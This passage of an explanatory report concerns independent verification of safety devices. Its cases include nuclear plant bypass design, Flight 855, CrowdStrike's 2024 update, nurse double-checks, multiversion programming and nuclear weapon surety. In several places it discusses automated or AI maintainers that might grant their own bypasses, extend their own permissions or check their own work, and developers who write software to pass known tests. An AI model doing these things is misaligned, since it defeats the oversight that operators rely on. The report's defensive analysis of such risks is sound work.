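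Automation would prevent some of these mistakes. If the logic unit tests a circuit with an internal signal, nobody has to disconnect a cable or close an isolation valve and then remember to undo it. The logic unit can also restore a trip limit from a stored copy and compare the two. At Olkiluoto, omissions and wrong settings together made up about a third of the single errors, so automatic restoration could have prevented at most that share, and probably less. More than half of the single errors involved problems such as overtightened parts, loose connections and damage to nearby equipment. Automatic tests would help with those only by giving people fewer reasons to open the cabinet.

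Self-tests would help even less with modifications, which caused half of the shared errors at Olkiluoto. New equipment brings new wiring and settings, and self-tests often miss design mistakes. A bug in automatic restoration could also disable every channel in the same way, while a technician who forgets to switch a device back on may disable only one.

### How to divide the steps

The protection system should be able to request a bypass, since it has the data to show which sensor is drifting and whether the others agree. It should not grant its own request if the bypass makes a shutdown less likely. It can act alone when the change makes a shutdown more likely. For example, if it detects a dead sensor, it can count that sensor as a vote for a shutdown and alert the operators, though this causes more false alarms and needless shutdowns. Human approval is only useful if requests are rare enough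 for the operator to read each one. An operator who gets 50 a day will soon approve them all, just as Washington Metro's controllers stopped responding to its alarms.

A time limit guards against a bypass being forgotten. If a test takes two hours, the permission might last four, and an extension would need a new approval from someone other than the maintainer. Sounding an alarm at the deadline and, if nobody responds, counting the sensor as a vote for a shutdown is safer than cancelling the bypass automatically. Automatic cancellation restores the software but can't open an isolation valve, so if the valve is still closed, the display would show three sensors in service while one is measuring trapped gas. A technician may also still be working on the equipment. The clock should be outside the logic unit's control, or the unit could keep extending its own permission.

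Hardware keys set limits that software can't override. A plant with one bypass key for all three sensors can't have two of them off at once if the key comes out of the lock only in the normal position and nobody keeps a spare. The key also protects against a compromised logic unit. Two-person rules for nuclear weapons provide similar protection, using people as well as locks. But using a key takes someone's time and works badly for nightly tests. A key is better reserved for work that disables a device or changes its program, with an alarm if it stays turned after the permit expires.

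A sensor can give a normal reading while it is still isolated, because a closed isolation valve can trap gas. Its reading may then agree with the other two until the vessel's pressure changes. A better way to confirm that the sensor is back on is to change the vessel's pressure by a bar or two and see whether the reading follows. A position switch on the isolation valve, wired directly to the control room, would give the operators separate evidence. Neither signal depends on the technician's memory or the logic unit's record of its commands.

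Someone still has to notice the signal, and operators at Three Mile Island missed the two lights. A plant starting up after maintenance can avoid relying on someone noticing by blocking the gas supply until the position switch shows that the isolation valve is open. This adds another part that can fail, and a faulty switch could delay production for hours. If a designer can remove the disabled position altogether, as TAV did with its pin, there is less to confirm.

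## Does a second checker catch what the first one missed?

A second checker can catch most of what the first one missed if the two are unlikely to make the same mistake. Often they share parts, tools or assumptions, and then the second check adds much less than people expect. Safety rules usually require a different person to do the second check, but they do less to ensure that this person uses different evidence.

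### The rules against checking your own work

US nuclear plants follow quality assurance criteria from 1970 known as Appendix B, published in the eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*. Criterion X requires inspections to be done by "individuals other than those who performed the activity being inspected". Criterion XVIII applies a similar rule to audits, which examine the whole quality programme instead of a single job. Auditors must have suitable training and may not have direct responsibility for the areas they audit.

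The inspector can still work for the same company. For design work, Criterion III explicitly lets the checker come from the same organisation as the designer. Criterion I adds some protection against pressure from management by requiring people who check safety work to report to managers senior enough to give them sufficient independence from cost and schedule.

Even an audit can turn into self-checking. A letter from the NRC describes suppliers that hired the same contractor every year to audit their whole quality programme, including the audits themselves. The contractor used their own work from the year before as evidence that the audits met Criterion XVIII. Auditors from NUPIC, a group of nuclear companies that jointly audits suppliers, objected that the contractor was evaluating their own work.

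Airlines have a similar rule for jobs that could endanger the aircraft if done badly. Under the eCFR's *Required inspection personnel*, nobody may inspect their own work, and inspectors must be under the control of an inspection unit while they inspect. Under a related rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), only the inspection unit's supervisors or a manager with overall responsibility for both inspection and maintenance can overrule an inspector. A maintenance supervisor therefore can't overrule an inspector to get the plane back in service sooner.

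The nuclear rule may become looser for some new plants. In July 2026 the NRC proposed an optional alternative, Appendix T, for plants that repeat a design already built and operated. Its criterion for inspection and acceptance testing doesn't specify who may inspect. People who did not do the design work would still have to check it, and independent assessment teams would have to be free from line management. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) adds that the NRC would stop overseeing suppliers where appropriate.

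In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards judged Appendix T an adequate substitute and suggested considering it for first-of-a-kind plants too. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance expected the final rule on 29 December 2026, according to its *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The proposed inspection criterion would not by itself stop technicians or logic units from inspecting their own work, though plants could keep separate inspectors under their own procedures.

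### The same omission on three engines

On 5 May 1983, Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, a TriStar, left Miami for Nassau with 172 people aboard. Near Nassau the oil pressure in one of its three engines fell, so the crew shut that engine down and turned back. Then the gauges for the other two engines showed the same problem. The crew suspected the gauges, because it seemed almost impossible for three engines to lose their oil at once, but both remaining engines stopped. The plane glided from about 13,000 feet to 4,000 before the crew restarted the first engine and landed in Miami with nobody hurt.

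The night before, mechanics had replaced a magnetic plug in each engine's oil system. The plugs collect metal particles, which give early warning of wear, and they need rubber rings to seal them. Plugs usually came with the rings fitted, but the ones the mechanics got that night had none. Two mechanics shared the job, and neither noticed that the rings were missing. They turned the engines over briefly to look for leaks and saw none, but in flight the oil leaked past all three plugs.

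The NTSB blamed the mechanics for not following the written procedure, supervisors for repeatedly failing to enforce it, and Eastern's managers for not acting effectively after similar incidents. The plane had three engines so that it could keep flying if one failed, but maintenance on a single night introduced the same fault in all three.

US rules now limit this kind of work on twin-engine planes that fly routes far from a diversion airport. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, adopted the limit in *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (Federal Register, 2007). An airline normally may not work on the same critical system on both sides of the plane in one visit if a mistake could make that system fail. The FAA soon corrected the wording because the original text would have forced airlines to schedule a separate visit for each critical system, according to its *Air carrier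 certification and operations*.

If an airline can't avoid working on both sides, it must either use different technicians for the two jobs or have one technician do both under the direct supervision of another qualified person. In either case, a qualified person must then test the systems on the ground, and in flight if the airline's programme requires it.

The test is the most valuable part of this exception. Flight 855 had two mechanics, but both used plugs from the same batch and expected the rings to be there, so splitting the engines between them did not prevent the omission. A ground run long enough to force oil past the plugs could have revealed the leak no matter what the mechanics believed.

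### Kinds and grades of independence

IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software and systems, divides independence into three kinds. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adapts them to AI-written software, but the distinctions apply equally well to a valve.

Technical independence means the checkers form their own understanding of the problem and don't rely on the developers' tools without testing them. A technician who checks a sensor with the same gauge a colleague used to calibrate it lacks technical independence. Managerial independence means a separate organisation decides what to check, how and when, and can report a problem without the developers' permission. Financial independence means the developers do not control the checkers' budget, which is hard to arrange when a company hires its own auditor.

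One kind of independence can be present without the others. Suppose a second program, written by a different company, checks the pressure vessel's logic unit. If the logic unit decides when the second program runs, the second program lacks managerial independence. If the second program also reads only the logic unit's log, it lacks technical independence as well. Sion and April apply the managerial rule to software by saying that the process that builds a program must not start, configure or stop its checker. They also want a checker to report faults without fixing them, because a checker that makes repairs becomes a second builder, with a conflict of interest in judging its own work.

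IEC 61508 grades assessors' independence by their organisational distance from the people whose work they assess. These grades apply to the functional safety assessment, an overall judgement of whether a protection system is safe enough, and not to every periodic test.

| Safety integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person who did not do the work |
| 2 | Another person, or another department if the system is new or complex |
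| 3 | Another department, or another organisation if the system is new or complex |
| 4 | Another organisation |

Having the assessor work for a separate organisation helps most against pressure to approve a product. Koopman imagines an assessor who works for the head of engineering. The head of engineering will get a large bonus if the product ships on time, and threatens to fire the assessor for refusing to approve it. That threat is harder to carry out if the assessor works for a separate organisation. Even then, a refusal may have no effect, because management can commission an independent assessment and ignore it.

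Whether a second checker comes from outside the company is a poor guide to whether they will catch what the first one missed. An assessor from another company may have learned from the same textbooks, read the same drawings and accepted the same wrong assumption about the hazard, while an operator on the plant's own night shift might know that a valve sticks in cold weather.

### One maintainer for every channel

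A protection system that maintains all its own redundant devices can repeat the Flight 855 mistake in software. Suppose the logic unit on the pressure vessel corrects for drift by multiplying each sensor's reading by a stored factor, and a bug changes that factor from 1.00 to 0.90 for all three sensors. At a true pressure of 80 bar, all three read 72, so the comparison test passes. The logic unit still orders a shutdown when the readings reach 90 bar, but the true pressure by then is 100 bar.

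If the logic unit had changed only one sensor and then waited a day, that sensor would have read 72 while the others read 80, and the comparison would have caught the bug. The order of the work therefore matters as much as who does it. But waiting helps only if the fault affects readings during the wait. If a bug distorts readings only above 85 bar and the pressure never rises that high during the day, the bug could go unnoticed on the first sensor and then spread to the other two.

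A real update went wrong in much the same way on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike's security program Falcon guards computers against intruders and regularly receives new detection rules over the internet. That morning a faulty set of rules crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world.

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published the following month, found that the new rules used 21 input values but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it read memory outside the list, and Windows crashed.

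CrowdStrike's second checker, a program that examined each set of rules before release, also expected 21 inputs, so it approved the file. Earlier rules had accepted any value in the last position, so Falcon never had to check it, and months of successful updates did not reveal the error.

Many customers ran a slightly older version of Falcon so that others would find any bugs first. This didn't help, because CrowdStrike sent the detection rules to everyone at once, regardless of version. A company with a main server and a backup lost both if both ran Falcon. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines kept crashing at startup before they could download the correction. Technicians had to delete the file by hand, often one machine at a time. CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages and given customers more control over when they arrive.

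The crash at least made the fault obvious. If the faulty rules had instead matched no intruders, the machines would have kept running without part of their protection, and the fault could have lasted much longer.

### How shared failures weaken redundancy

The beta factor, written β, is the share of a device's failures that also disable its redundant partners. Take two valves in series, either of which can protect the vessel. Each has 2 dangerous failures per million hours, no self-tests, and a yearly test on the same day as the other. In a year, each has a chance λT of about 0.0175 of failing. If the valves fail independently, the earlier formula for two devices tested on the same day gives:

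PFD ≈ (λT)²/3 ≈ 0.0001

Now suppose a share β of the failures disables both valves. The rest still have to coincide, but each shared failure is enough on its own:

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

With β at 10%, the first term is about 0.00008 and the second about 0.0009. The total is close to 0.001, nearly ten times the figure for independent valves, and over nine-tenths of it comes from shared failures. Adding a third valve, where any one of the three is enough, barely changes the total.

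| Share of failures in common | PFD of two valves | PFD of three valves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 0.00009 |
| 5% | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| 10% | 0.001 | 0.0009 |

In this example, shared failures outweigh coincidental ones once β passes about 1.2%. The threshold is lower for more reliable valves, because their independent failures coincide less often. Above the threshold, money would usually be better spent on removing a shared cause than on adding another identical valve.

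Engineers rarely measure β directly. Two valves with these numbers would suffer a shared failure about once in 570 years, so no single plant will have enough of them to estimate β. IEC 61508 provides a checklist, which typically leads to a β between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. A design gets credit on the checklist if different people maintain the channels at different times, but it would not get that credit if a single program maintained them all.

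The Finnish maintenance records give a rough idea of how often people's errors are shared. At Olkiluoto, about 6% were. This figure is not a β, because it counts errors instead of device failures and many of the single errors involved equipment with no redundant partner. For an automatic update that reaches every channel at once, the share could be close to 100%.

### What a dependent checker misses

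Human checkers can share failures too. The standard way to estimate the effect is THERP, a method from the 1983 *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the NRC. THERP has five levels of dependence between one person's error and the next person's. It starts with the chance that the checker would miss an error when working alone, then raises that chance according to the level of dependence.

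Suppose technicians leave a safety device disabled after 1 in 100 tests, and a checker working alone would miss 1 in 100 of those errors.

| Dependence | Chance that the checker also misses it | With N = 1% | Devices left disabled per 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6% | 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15% | 15 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50% | 50 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

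The formula for moderate dependence can be written as 1/7 + (6/7)N, as if the checker repeated the technician's mistake one time in seven and otherwise worked independently. The checker repeats it one time in 20 under low dependence and one time in two under high dependence.

Making the checker more careful therefore has little effect unless dependence also falls. At moderate dependence, cutting N from 1% to 0.1% lowers the share of missed errors only from 15.1% to 14.4%. Giving the checker a separate drawing and sending them to the valve alone would cut the share from 15.1% to 6% if it reduced dependence from moderate to low.

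Swain and Guttmann chose these levels largely by judgement, so 15% is a planning figure and not a measured rate. Analysts also have to judge which level fits, usually by asking whether the two people work close together in time and place and use the same cues. For routine tasks, Swain and Guttmann assume that someone checking from written instructions misses one error in ten and that a second checker misses one in two. They count no further benefit from a third.

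### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals offer some of the best evidence on second checks, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed ten observational studies, two randomised trials on wards and one randomised trial in a simulation. It rated only three of the 13 as good quality. One of those found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no association, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

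Westbrook and colleagues (2021) then ran a much larger study at a children's hospital in Australia, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses, and the researchers identified errors by comparing what the nurses gave with what doctors had prescribed. The observers also noted whether each second check was independent or "primed", meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for instance by reading out the dose and asking whether it was right.

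The hospital's policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses complied almost every time, but hardly ever independently:

- 3,296 doses had a primed double-check
- 231 had only a single check
- 36 had an independent double-check

Among doses for which policy required a double-check, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check than with a single check, a difference well within the range of chance (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 21% higher). Where policy did not require a double-check, nurses chose to do one for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. They may have asked for help when something looked wrong, which is when a colleague is most useful. More careful nurses may also have asked more often, in which case the check itself explains less of the difference.

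The study is strong evidence that routine primed checks did little at this hospital. It included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether they work. Nurses on a busy ward had a reason to prefer primed checks, which let two people finish one task together instead of doing it twice.

### Programs that fail together

If people influence each other when they work side by side, separating them completely should help. Engineers have hoped to apply this to software by having several teams write the same program in isolation, then using the majority output. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a system that determines whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200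 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with a separate reference program's.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce. Eight programs failed at once on two of those inputs.

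A later analysis found that some students had made essentially the same logical mistake. Others had made unrelated mistakes that happened to cause failures on the same difficult inputs, such as unusual arrangements of points. The students had worked separately and hadn't copied each other, but they were all solving the same problem, and parts of it were hard for everyone.

Voting still helped a lot. Across all possible groups of three programs, the published counts imply that a majority would have been wrong on about 37 inputs in a million, which is about 19 times better than the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been only about one in a million. An engineer who assumed independence in a safety case would therefore have overstated the system's reliability by a factor of more than 30.

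The experiment used students and a small program, so separate teams of professionals might do better or worse. The result is still a good reason not to multiply two small failure rates just because different people did the work.

Sion and April tested a different kind of separation, in which the checker starts without the builder's notes. An AI model wrote three small programs and its own tests for them. A second copy of the same model, which had not seen the first one's reasoning or tests, then wrote separate tests, working first from the specification alone and then looking at the program. Over five runs, the builder's tests detected an average of 85.1% of the 46 faults the researchers had seeded, and the second copy's tests detected 95.4%.

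The fresh copy did better than the builder because it tested subtle behaviour that the builder had programmed correctly but overlooked when writing tests. A model from another company detected 85.1%, no better than the builder, but the study included only one such model, so the effect of its different origin can't be separated from that of its ability. Most of the fresh copy's success came from the tests it wrote before it saw the program. A person can easily do the same by writing down the expected reading before looking at the technician's result. Copies of a model may still share errors from their training.

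### When a second check is worth its cost

A second check pays for itself when the errors it catches would cost more than the check does:

p × (1 − m) × L > c

Here p is the chance that the first person leaves an error, m is the chance that the checker misses it, L is the average loss from an uncaught error, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a technician leaves the vessel's only shut-off valve disabled after 1 test in 100, and nobody finds out until the next yearly test. If the valve has a 10% chance of being needed that year and a burst would cost $50 million, L is $5 million. The expected loss per test is then $50,000.

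A colleague who signs the form after hearing the technician's account might miss half of the errors. That check costs $200 and removes about $25,000 of expected loss, leaving another $25,000. A colleague who goes to the valve alone, with a separate drawing, might miss only 6%, leaving $3,000. When the stakes are this high, almost any second check looks worthwhile compared with none, so it is more useful to compare different ways of checking.

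The formula assumes that the technician works as carefully with a checker as without one. If the technician relaxes and p rises from 1% to 2%, a checker who misses half of the errors lets through as many as there would have been with no checker. Each check also takes time that could go to other checks. The double-checks that Westbrook and colleagues observed took 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. A hospital might prevent more errors by spending those hours on independent checks of the few medicines that can kill a patient at ten times the right dose.

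False alarms are another drawback of a second checker. When Sion and April used the fresh copy's tests to decide whether a program was fit for release, the tests rejected a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. Much of this happened because the researchers' equipment ran some of the tests wrongly. With that corrected, the tests still rejected 8 of the 15. In one case the builder worked out that the equipment was at fault and left its program unchanged. A plant that treated every such verdict as final would waste time on sound devices, and staff might learn to ignore the checker. Someone has to be able to examine a disputed result, preferably someone who doesn't gain from an early restart.

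The easiest way to make a second check of a safety device less dependent on the first is often to test something physical, such as whether a sensor follows a small change in the vessel's pressure. That test can also miss faults, including one that appears only at high pressure, but few of the faults it misses are likely to be ones that a tired technician or a buggy program would leave behind.

A long run of clean results doesn't show that a plant's second checks are working. If a checker finds nothing wrong in 1,000 jobs, the technicians may be excellent or the checker may be signing without looking. Seeded faults can distinguish the two. If a supervisor secretly mislabels 20 training valves, a checker who misses 6% of errors will overlook about one, and a checker who misses half will overlook about ten.

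## Who checks the safety devices of nuclear weapons and warning systems?

The crews who maintain US nuclear weapons do not approve their own safety rules or certify themselves, and separate organisations cross-check the most critical software. Inside the weapons, the main safety devices rely on physical properties that need little upkeep. The missile warning system had weaker separation, and its own test data and test messages caused false reports of a Soviet attack in 1979 and 1980.

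### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it, and must never detonate otherwise. Insiders call this the always/never rule, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official Department of Defense handbook. They use "surety" to mean the safety, security and control that the rule requires.

Keeping a warhead ready to work can conflict with keeping it safe from accidental detonation. Suppose a warhead works only if two switches close on command, and each has a 1% chance of sticking open. The warhead then works about 98% of the time. If one switch jams closed, the figure rises to 99%, because only one switch can now fail to close. But the warhead has lost one of its two barriers against an accidental detonation. A maintainer scored only on readiness would repair a switch that stuck open but would gain nothing by repairing one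 that jammed closed. A test of whether the warhead responds to commands would not reveal the jammed switch.

Something similar may have happened with US land-based missiles. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command, which operated the missiles, had for years kept the code for their electronic locks at eight zeros so that the locks could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using that code.

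The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) applies the always/never distinction to software too. If a program fails to pass on an operator's command to arm a weapon, that is generally a reliability problem, but failing to pass on the operator's decision to cancel is a safety problem. The manual suggests adding a small, separate device that monitors regular "keep alive" messages from the main processor and turns off every critical function if they stop. An ordinary watchdog timer restarts a processor to keep it working, whereas this device gives safety priority over reliability.

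Designers must also meet numerical limits. Before a weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident, before the enabling signals arrive, the limit is one in a million.

Too few accidents have happened to confirm that the chance of a nuclear detonation is as low as one in a million per accident. In *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, Donnell (2011) counts 32 accidents in which a weapon's conventional explosive burned or detonated, or radioactive material escaped. None caused even a partial nuclear detonation. If each accident had the same chance of causing one, that record would show with 95% confidence only that the chance was below about 9%. Confirming the one-in-a-million limit would take about three million accidents without a nuclear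 detonation.

### Safety devices that need little maintenance

Donnell worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs weapon safety systems around physical properties because testing alone can't establish that a weapon is safe. Engineers once assumed that in an accident, soldered joints would come apart or a short circuit would turn the bomb into a dud. Later tests showed that damaged wiring and circuit boards behaved unpredictably and could let electricity reach the circuits that charge the weapon.

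Accidents also showed that sensing a bomb's surroundings was not enough. In 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell out. An accidental fall exposes a bomb to nearly the same conditions as a deliberate release, so a device that senses only the fall can't tell them apart. Sandia's answer rests on three principles:

- **Isolation:** a barrier keeps electrical energy, such as lightning, away from the parts needed for a nuclear detonation.
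- **Incompatibility:** switches called stronglinks let energy through the barrier only after receiving a distinctive pattern of long and short pulses, which an accident is very unlikely to reproduce. A wrong pattern locks the switch.
- **Inoperability:** a part called a weaklink, which the weapon needs in order to detonate, fails permanently before the barrier or the stronglinks do.

Suppose a fuel fire surrounds a warhead whose weaklink fails at 200°C and whose barrier holds until 600°C. By the time the barrier fails and lets stray electricity through, the warhead can no longer detonate. Designers try to put the weaklink beside the stronglink so that they heat up together.

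Modern weapons have two stronglinks with different patterns, so one flaw should not defeat both. A person has to enter the first pattern, which designers are not allowed to store in the weapon. The second often comes from a subsystem that checks whether the weapon is following its expected flight path.

These devices leave a maintainer less to get wrong. A shut-off valve has to receive a command and move, but a weaklink only has to melt or break, and nobody can forget to switch it back on. The Energy Department, which builds and dismantles the weapons, ranks protective measures accordingly in its *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026). Its staff and contractors must remove a hazard if they can, then use engineered measures, preferably passive ones, and rely on procedures only where engineering can't control the hazard. They need two independent measures against every credible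 path to an unintended nuclear detonation. Working without the second measure requires an under secretary's approval, which can be given only if other means make the work safe enough.

Passive devices still need checking, but much of it happens in the factory. Testing whether a weaklink fails at the right temperature destroys it, so Sandia relies on tight control of designs, materials and manufacturing, and on tests of samples from the stockpile. If a bad batch of material made every weaklink too strong, routine maintenance would probably never find the fault. The designers must prove that a design is safe, while colleagues and independent assessors try to show that it isn't. Donnell concedes that some parts of every design fall short of the ideal.

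### Who may touch a weapon and who sets the rules

At least two qualified people must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. This two-person concept is meant to stop a lone individual from making a mistake or carrying out an unauthorised procedure, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013). Both people had to know the safety requirements of the task and be able to spot a wrong step promptly. They could break the rule if an emergency immediately threatened people or the security of a weapon, but a war exercise did not count as an emergency. The Air Force later replaced this instruction with a broader one, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020).

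The two-person concept is probably better at preventing sabotage than at preventing honest mistakes. A saboteur needs an accomplice or a very inattentive partner. But two people working side by side from the same instructions can share a misunderstanding, as the nurses doing primed checks could, so having two people present does not by itself make a check independent.

The Energy Department uses the label Sigma 14 for information about how someone could deliberately set off a nuclear weapon without authority, including ways around its safety devices. Nobody with Sigma 14 access may serve on a two-person team that could get access to a weapon. The ban doesn't cover Sigma 15, the category for the design of the controls on a weapon's use. An automated maintainer with complete design files and control of the test equipment would have both the knowledge and the opportunity that the Sigma 14 rule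 keeps apart.

The main rules above the maintenance crew are in DoD Instruction 3150.02, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024).

| Layer | Who is responsible | What a maintenance unit cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | An under secretary of defense approves them | Relax its own rules |
| Certification | The Army, Navy or Air Force department certifies people, procedures, equipment, software and units | Declare itself fit for nuclear work |
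| Technical inspections | The military departments inspect, and a separate defence agency oversees inspections and trains inspectors | Keep a failed inspection quiet |
| Safety studies | A joint safety group reviews each weapon system | Judge its own system safe |

The military department must notify a senior Pentagon official of a failed inspection within 24 hours, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff confirms receipt. The Energy Department's nuclear agency has a vote in the joint safety group under a companion order (Department of Energy, 2026). The agency does not operate the bombers or missiles and has less to gain from keeping them available.

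Analysts also study how an entire weapon system could launch by accident or without authorization. They work from design data and operating procedures, and often use fault trees, which trace a bad outcome back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Modifying the system can create new combinations, so analysts have to keep the analysis up to date.

Certification matters because senior commanders can withdraw it. In January 2010 the head of the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center called for suspending a munitions squadron at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico, and a higher commander ordered it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The squadron had to stop its usual work on nuclear weapons while it made changes.

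### The independent cross-check of software

The Air Force requires its strictest software check, the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, for programs that could create or alter a critical signal, such as a command to arm or launch. The checkers must be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers. The two groups can't belong to the same company, and if both are in government, they can't share a manager below the head of a major command or agency.

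The checkers write their own requirements and tests and look for sabotage as well as mistakes. They get most of their tools from the original suppliers, not from the developers. They then rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result, bit for bit, with the version the developers delivered. If someone secretly added instructions to the delivered file, the two versions would differ.

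This comparison can miss malicious code added by the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program. Both groups should use the same compiler, so any malicious instruction it adds will appear in both versions, and they will still match. The Air Force tries to prevent this by having developers buy such tools without letting the supplier know that they are for a nuclear weapon.

The checkers also keep their methods secret from the developers. Their fault reports should not reveal which test found a fault, and former checkers may not join the development team for at least three years. A developer who knows the tests can write software that passes them without being safe, much as a company that knows the inspection date can lubricate its valve the day before. However, developers may take longer to reproduce a fault if they don't know how the checkers found it.

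The checking organisation is not fully independent, because the programme office that manages the weapon system chooses it. The Air Force Safety Center must approve the choice, and the checkers send their final report and any evidence of sabotage directly to the Center to reduce the office's influence over the findings.

An independent organisation should normally evaluate any test equipment program that checks the parts that make a weapon safe and could wrongly pass a faulty one. This evaluation is less demanding than the cross-check, since the evaluators may use the developers' test procedures and don't have to search for sabotage. Developers may do the testing themselves for some updates that are unlikely to affect critical signals, but the Safety Center decides which updates qualify.

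The Air Force also bans continuous delivery of nuclear-critical software. Companies that use this method release frequent updates after mostly automated tests, without waiting for an outside organisation to check each one. Other software on the same weapon system can be updated this way if it can't send data or commands to the nuclear-critical software. The ban delays useful fixes, but it also makes it harder for one bad update to reach every weapon at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty update reached its customers.

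### What changed in 2024

The 2024 instruction replaced the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013). Both versions set four standards. The first three, which hardly changed, aim to prevent a nuclear detonation in an accident, a deliberate launch or arming without authority, and an inadvertent launch or arming. The fourth used to call only for adequate security but now requires measures against unauthorised access or actions "by physical or digital means". The Sigma 14 ban was already in the older version.

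According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the standards had not changed in substance since 1960, while newer weapon systems depended increasingly on digital technology. The reissued instruction therefore adds duties on cybersecurity and on risks from suppliers.

The instruction's definitions still leave a gap for remote maintenance. They define access to a weapon as being close enough to tamper with it or damage it, but a program can adjust a weapon system over a network without being near the weapon. The fourth standard would cover the program's actions, but the two-person concept and the Sigma 14 ban would not clearly apply, because both were written for people near a weapon.

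The revised standard may also not be fully in force. Under the instruction, changes to the standards take effect only after the Pentagon and the armed services issue more detailed rules. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) implements the instruction, but it also relies on a Department of Defense (2014) manual that predates the change by a decade.

### When tests looked like attacks

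NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, collects data from satellites and radars. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and the President's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and found that none had detected a missile. The alarm lasted about six minutes.

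The attack was a training scenario. NORAD was testing software on computers connected to the live warning system, and the simulated missiles appeared on the real displays. Investigators could not reproduce exactly how this happened. NORAD then built a separate test centre in Colorado Springs so that staff no longer had to test software on the live system.

The next false alarms came from a continuous test of the communication lines between NORAD and other command posts. NORAD's test messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip in the equipment that sent them began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles, then about 200, and bomber crews started their engines.

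NORAD's own sensors showed no attack, and the numbers on screens at different command posts did not match, so officers soon concluded that the warning was false. Engineers left the equipment running in the same arrangement, hoping to find the fault. Three days later there was another false warning, and the bomber crews started their engines again. The engineers then traced the problem to a 46-cent chip.

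Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reviewed the incidents for the Senate Armed Services Committee later that year. They concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had recognised the machines' mistakes in time. That is fair up to a point, but they also counted 147 occasions in 18 months when officers had to assess whether unusual data might mean an attack. In 1981 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, was more critical of how the Pentagon had managed NORAD's computers.

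The test messages lacked a basic error check, such as a checksum, which would have let the receiver reject a message whose zeros had turned into twos. The main computer has to calculate the checksum before the message reaches the equipment that might corrupt it, or the checksum will match the corrupted message. After the June alarms, NORAD added error checks and changed the test messages so they no longer looked like reports of an attack.

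Both kinds of false alarm came from tests that closely imitated the real thing. Realism usually improves a test, but it also makes the test more harmful if it is taken as real. The automatic reactor test described earlier carries a similar risk. If the tag on its test signal failed, the reactor would shut down needlessly, which is expensive but safe. A warning system has no equally safe way to fail, since both a false alarm and a missed attack could be catastrophic.

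Evidence from outside the faulty equipment protected the warning system. The officers checked the warning with the sensor stations rather than with the computers that had issued it, much as an operator who doubts a valve's log can check the pressure downstream.

### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

On 29 August 2007, a crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52. The missiles were going to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana for retirement, and all 12 should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear ones. The plane stood overnight at Minot and flew to Barksdale the next day. Nobody realised the nuclear warheads were aboard until a crew there began to unload the plane that evening. For about 36 hours, the six warheads had none of the special protection that nuclear weapons require.

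Several checks should have caught the mistake. The crew in the storage building did not examine all the missiles, and the crew that towed them away did not inspect them either. The control centre did not verify the missiles' status in its records. On the plane, a navigator inspected only the wing that carried the dummy warheads.

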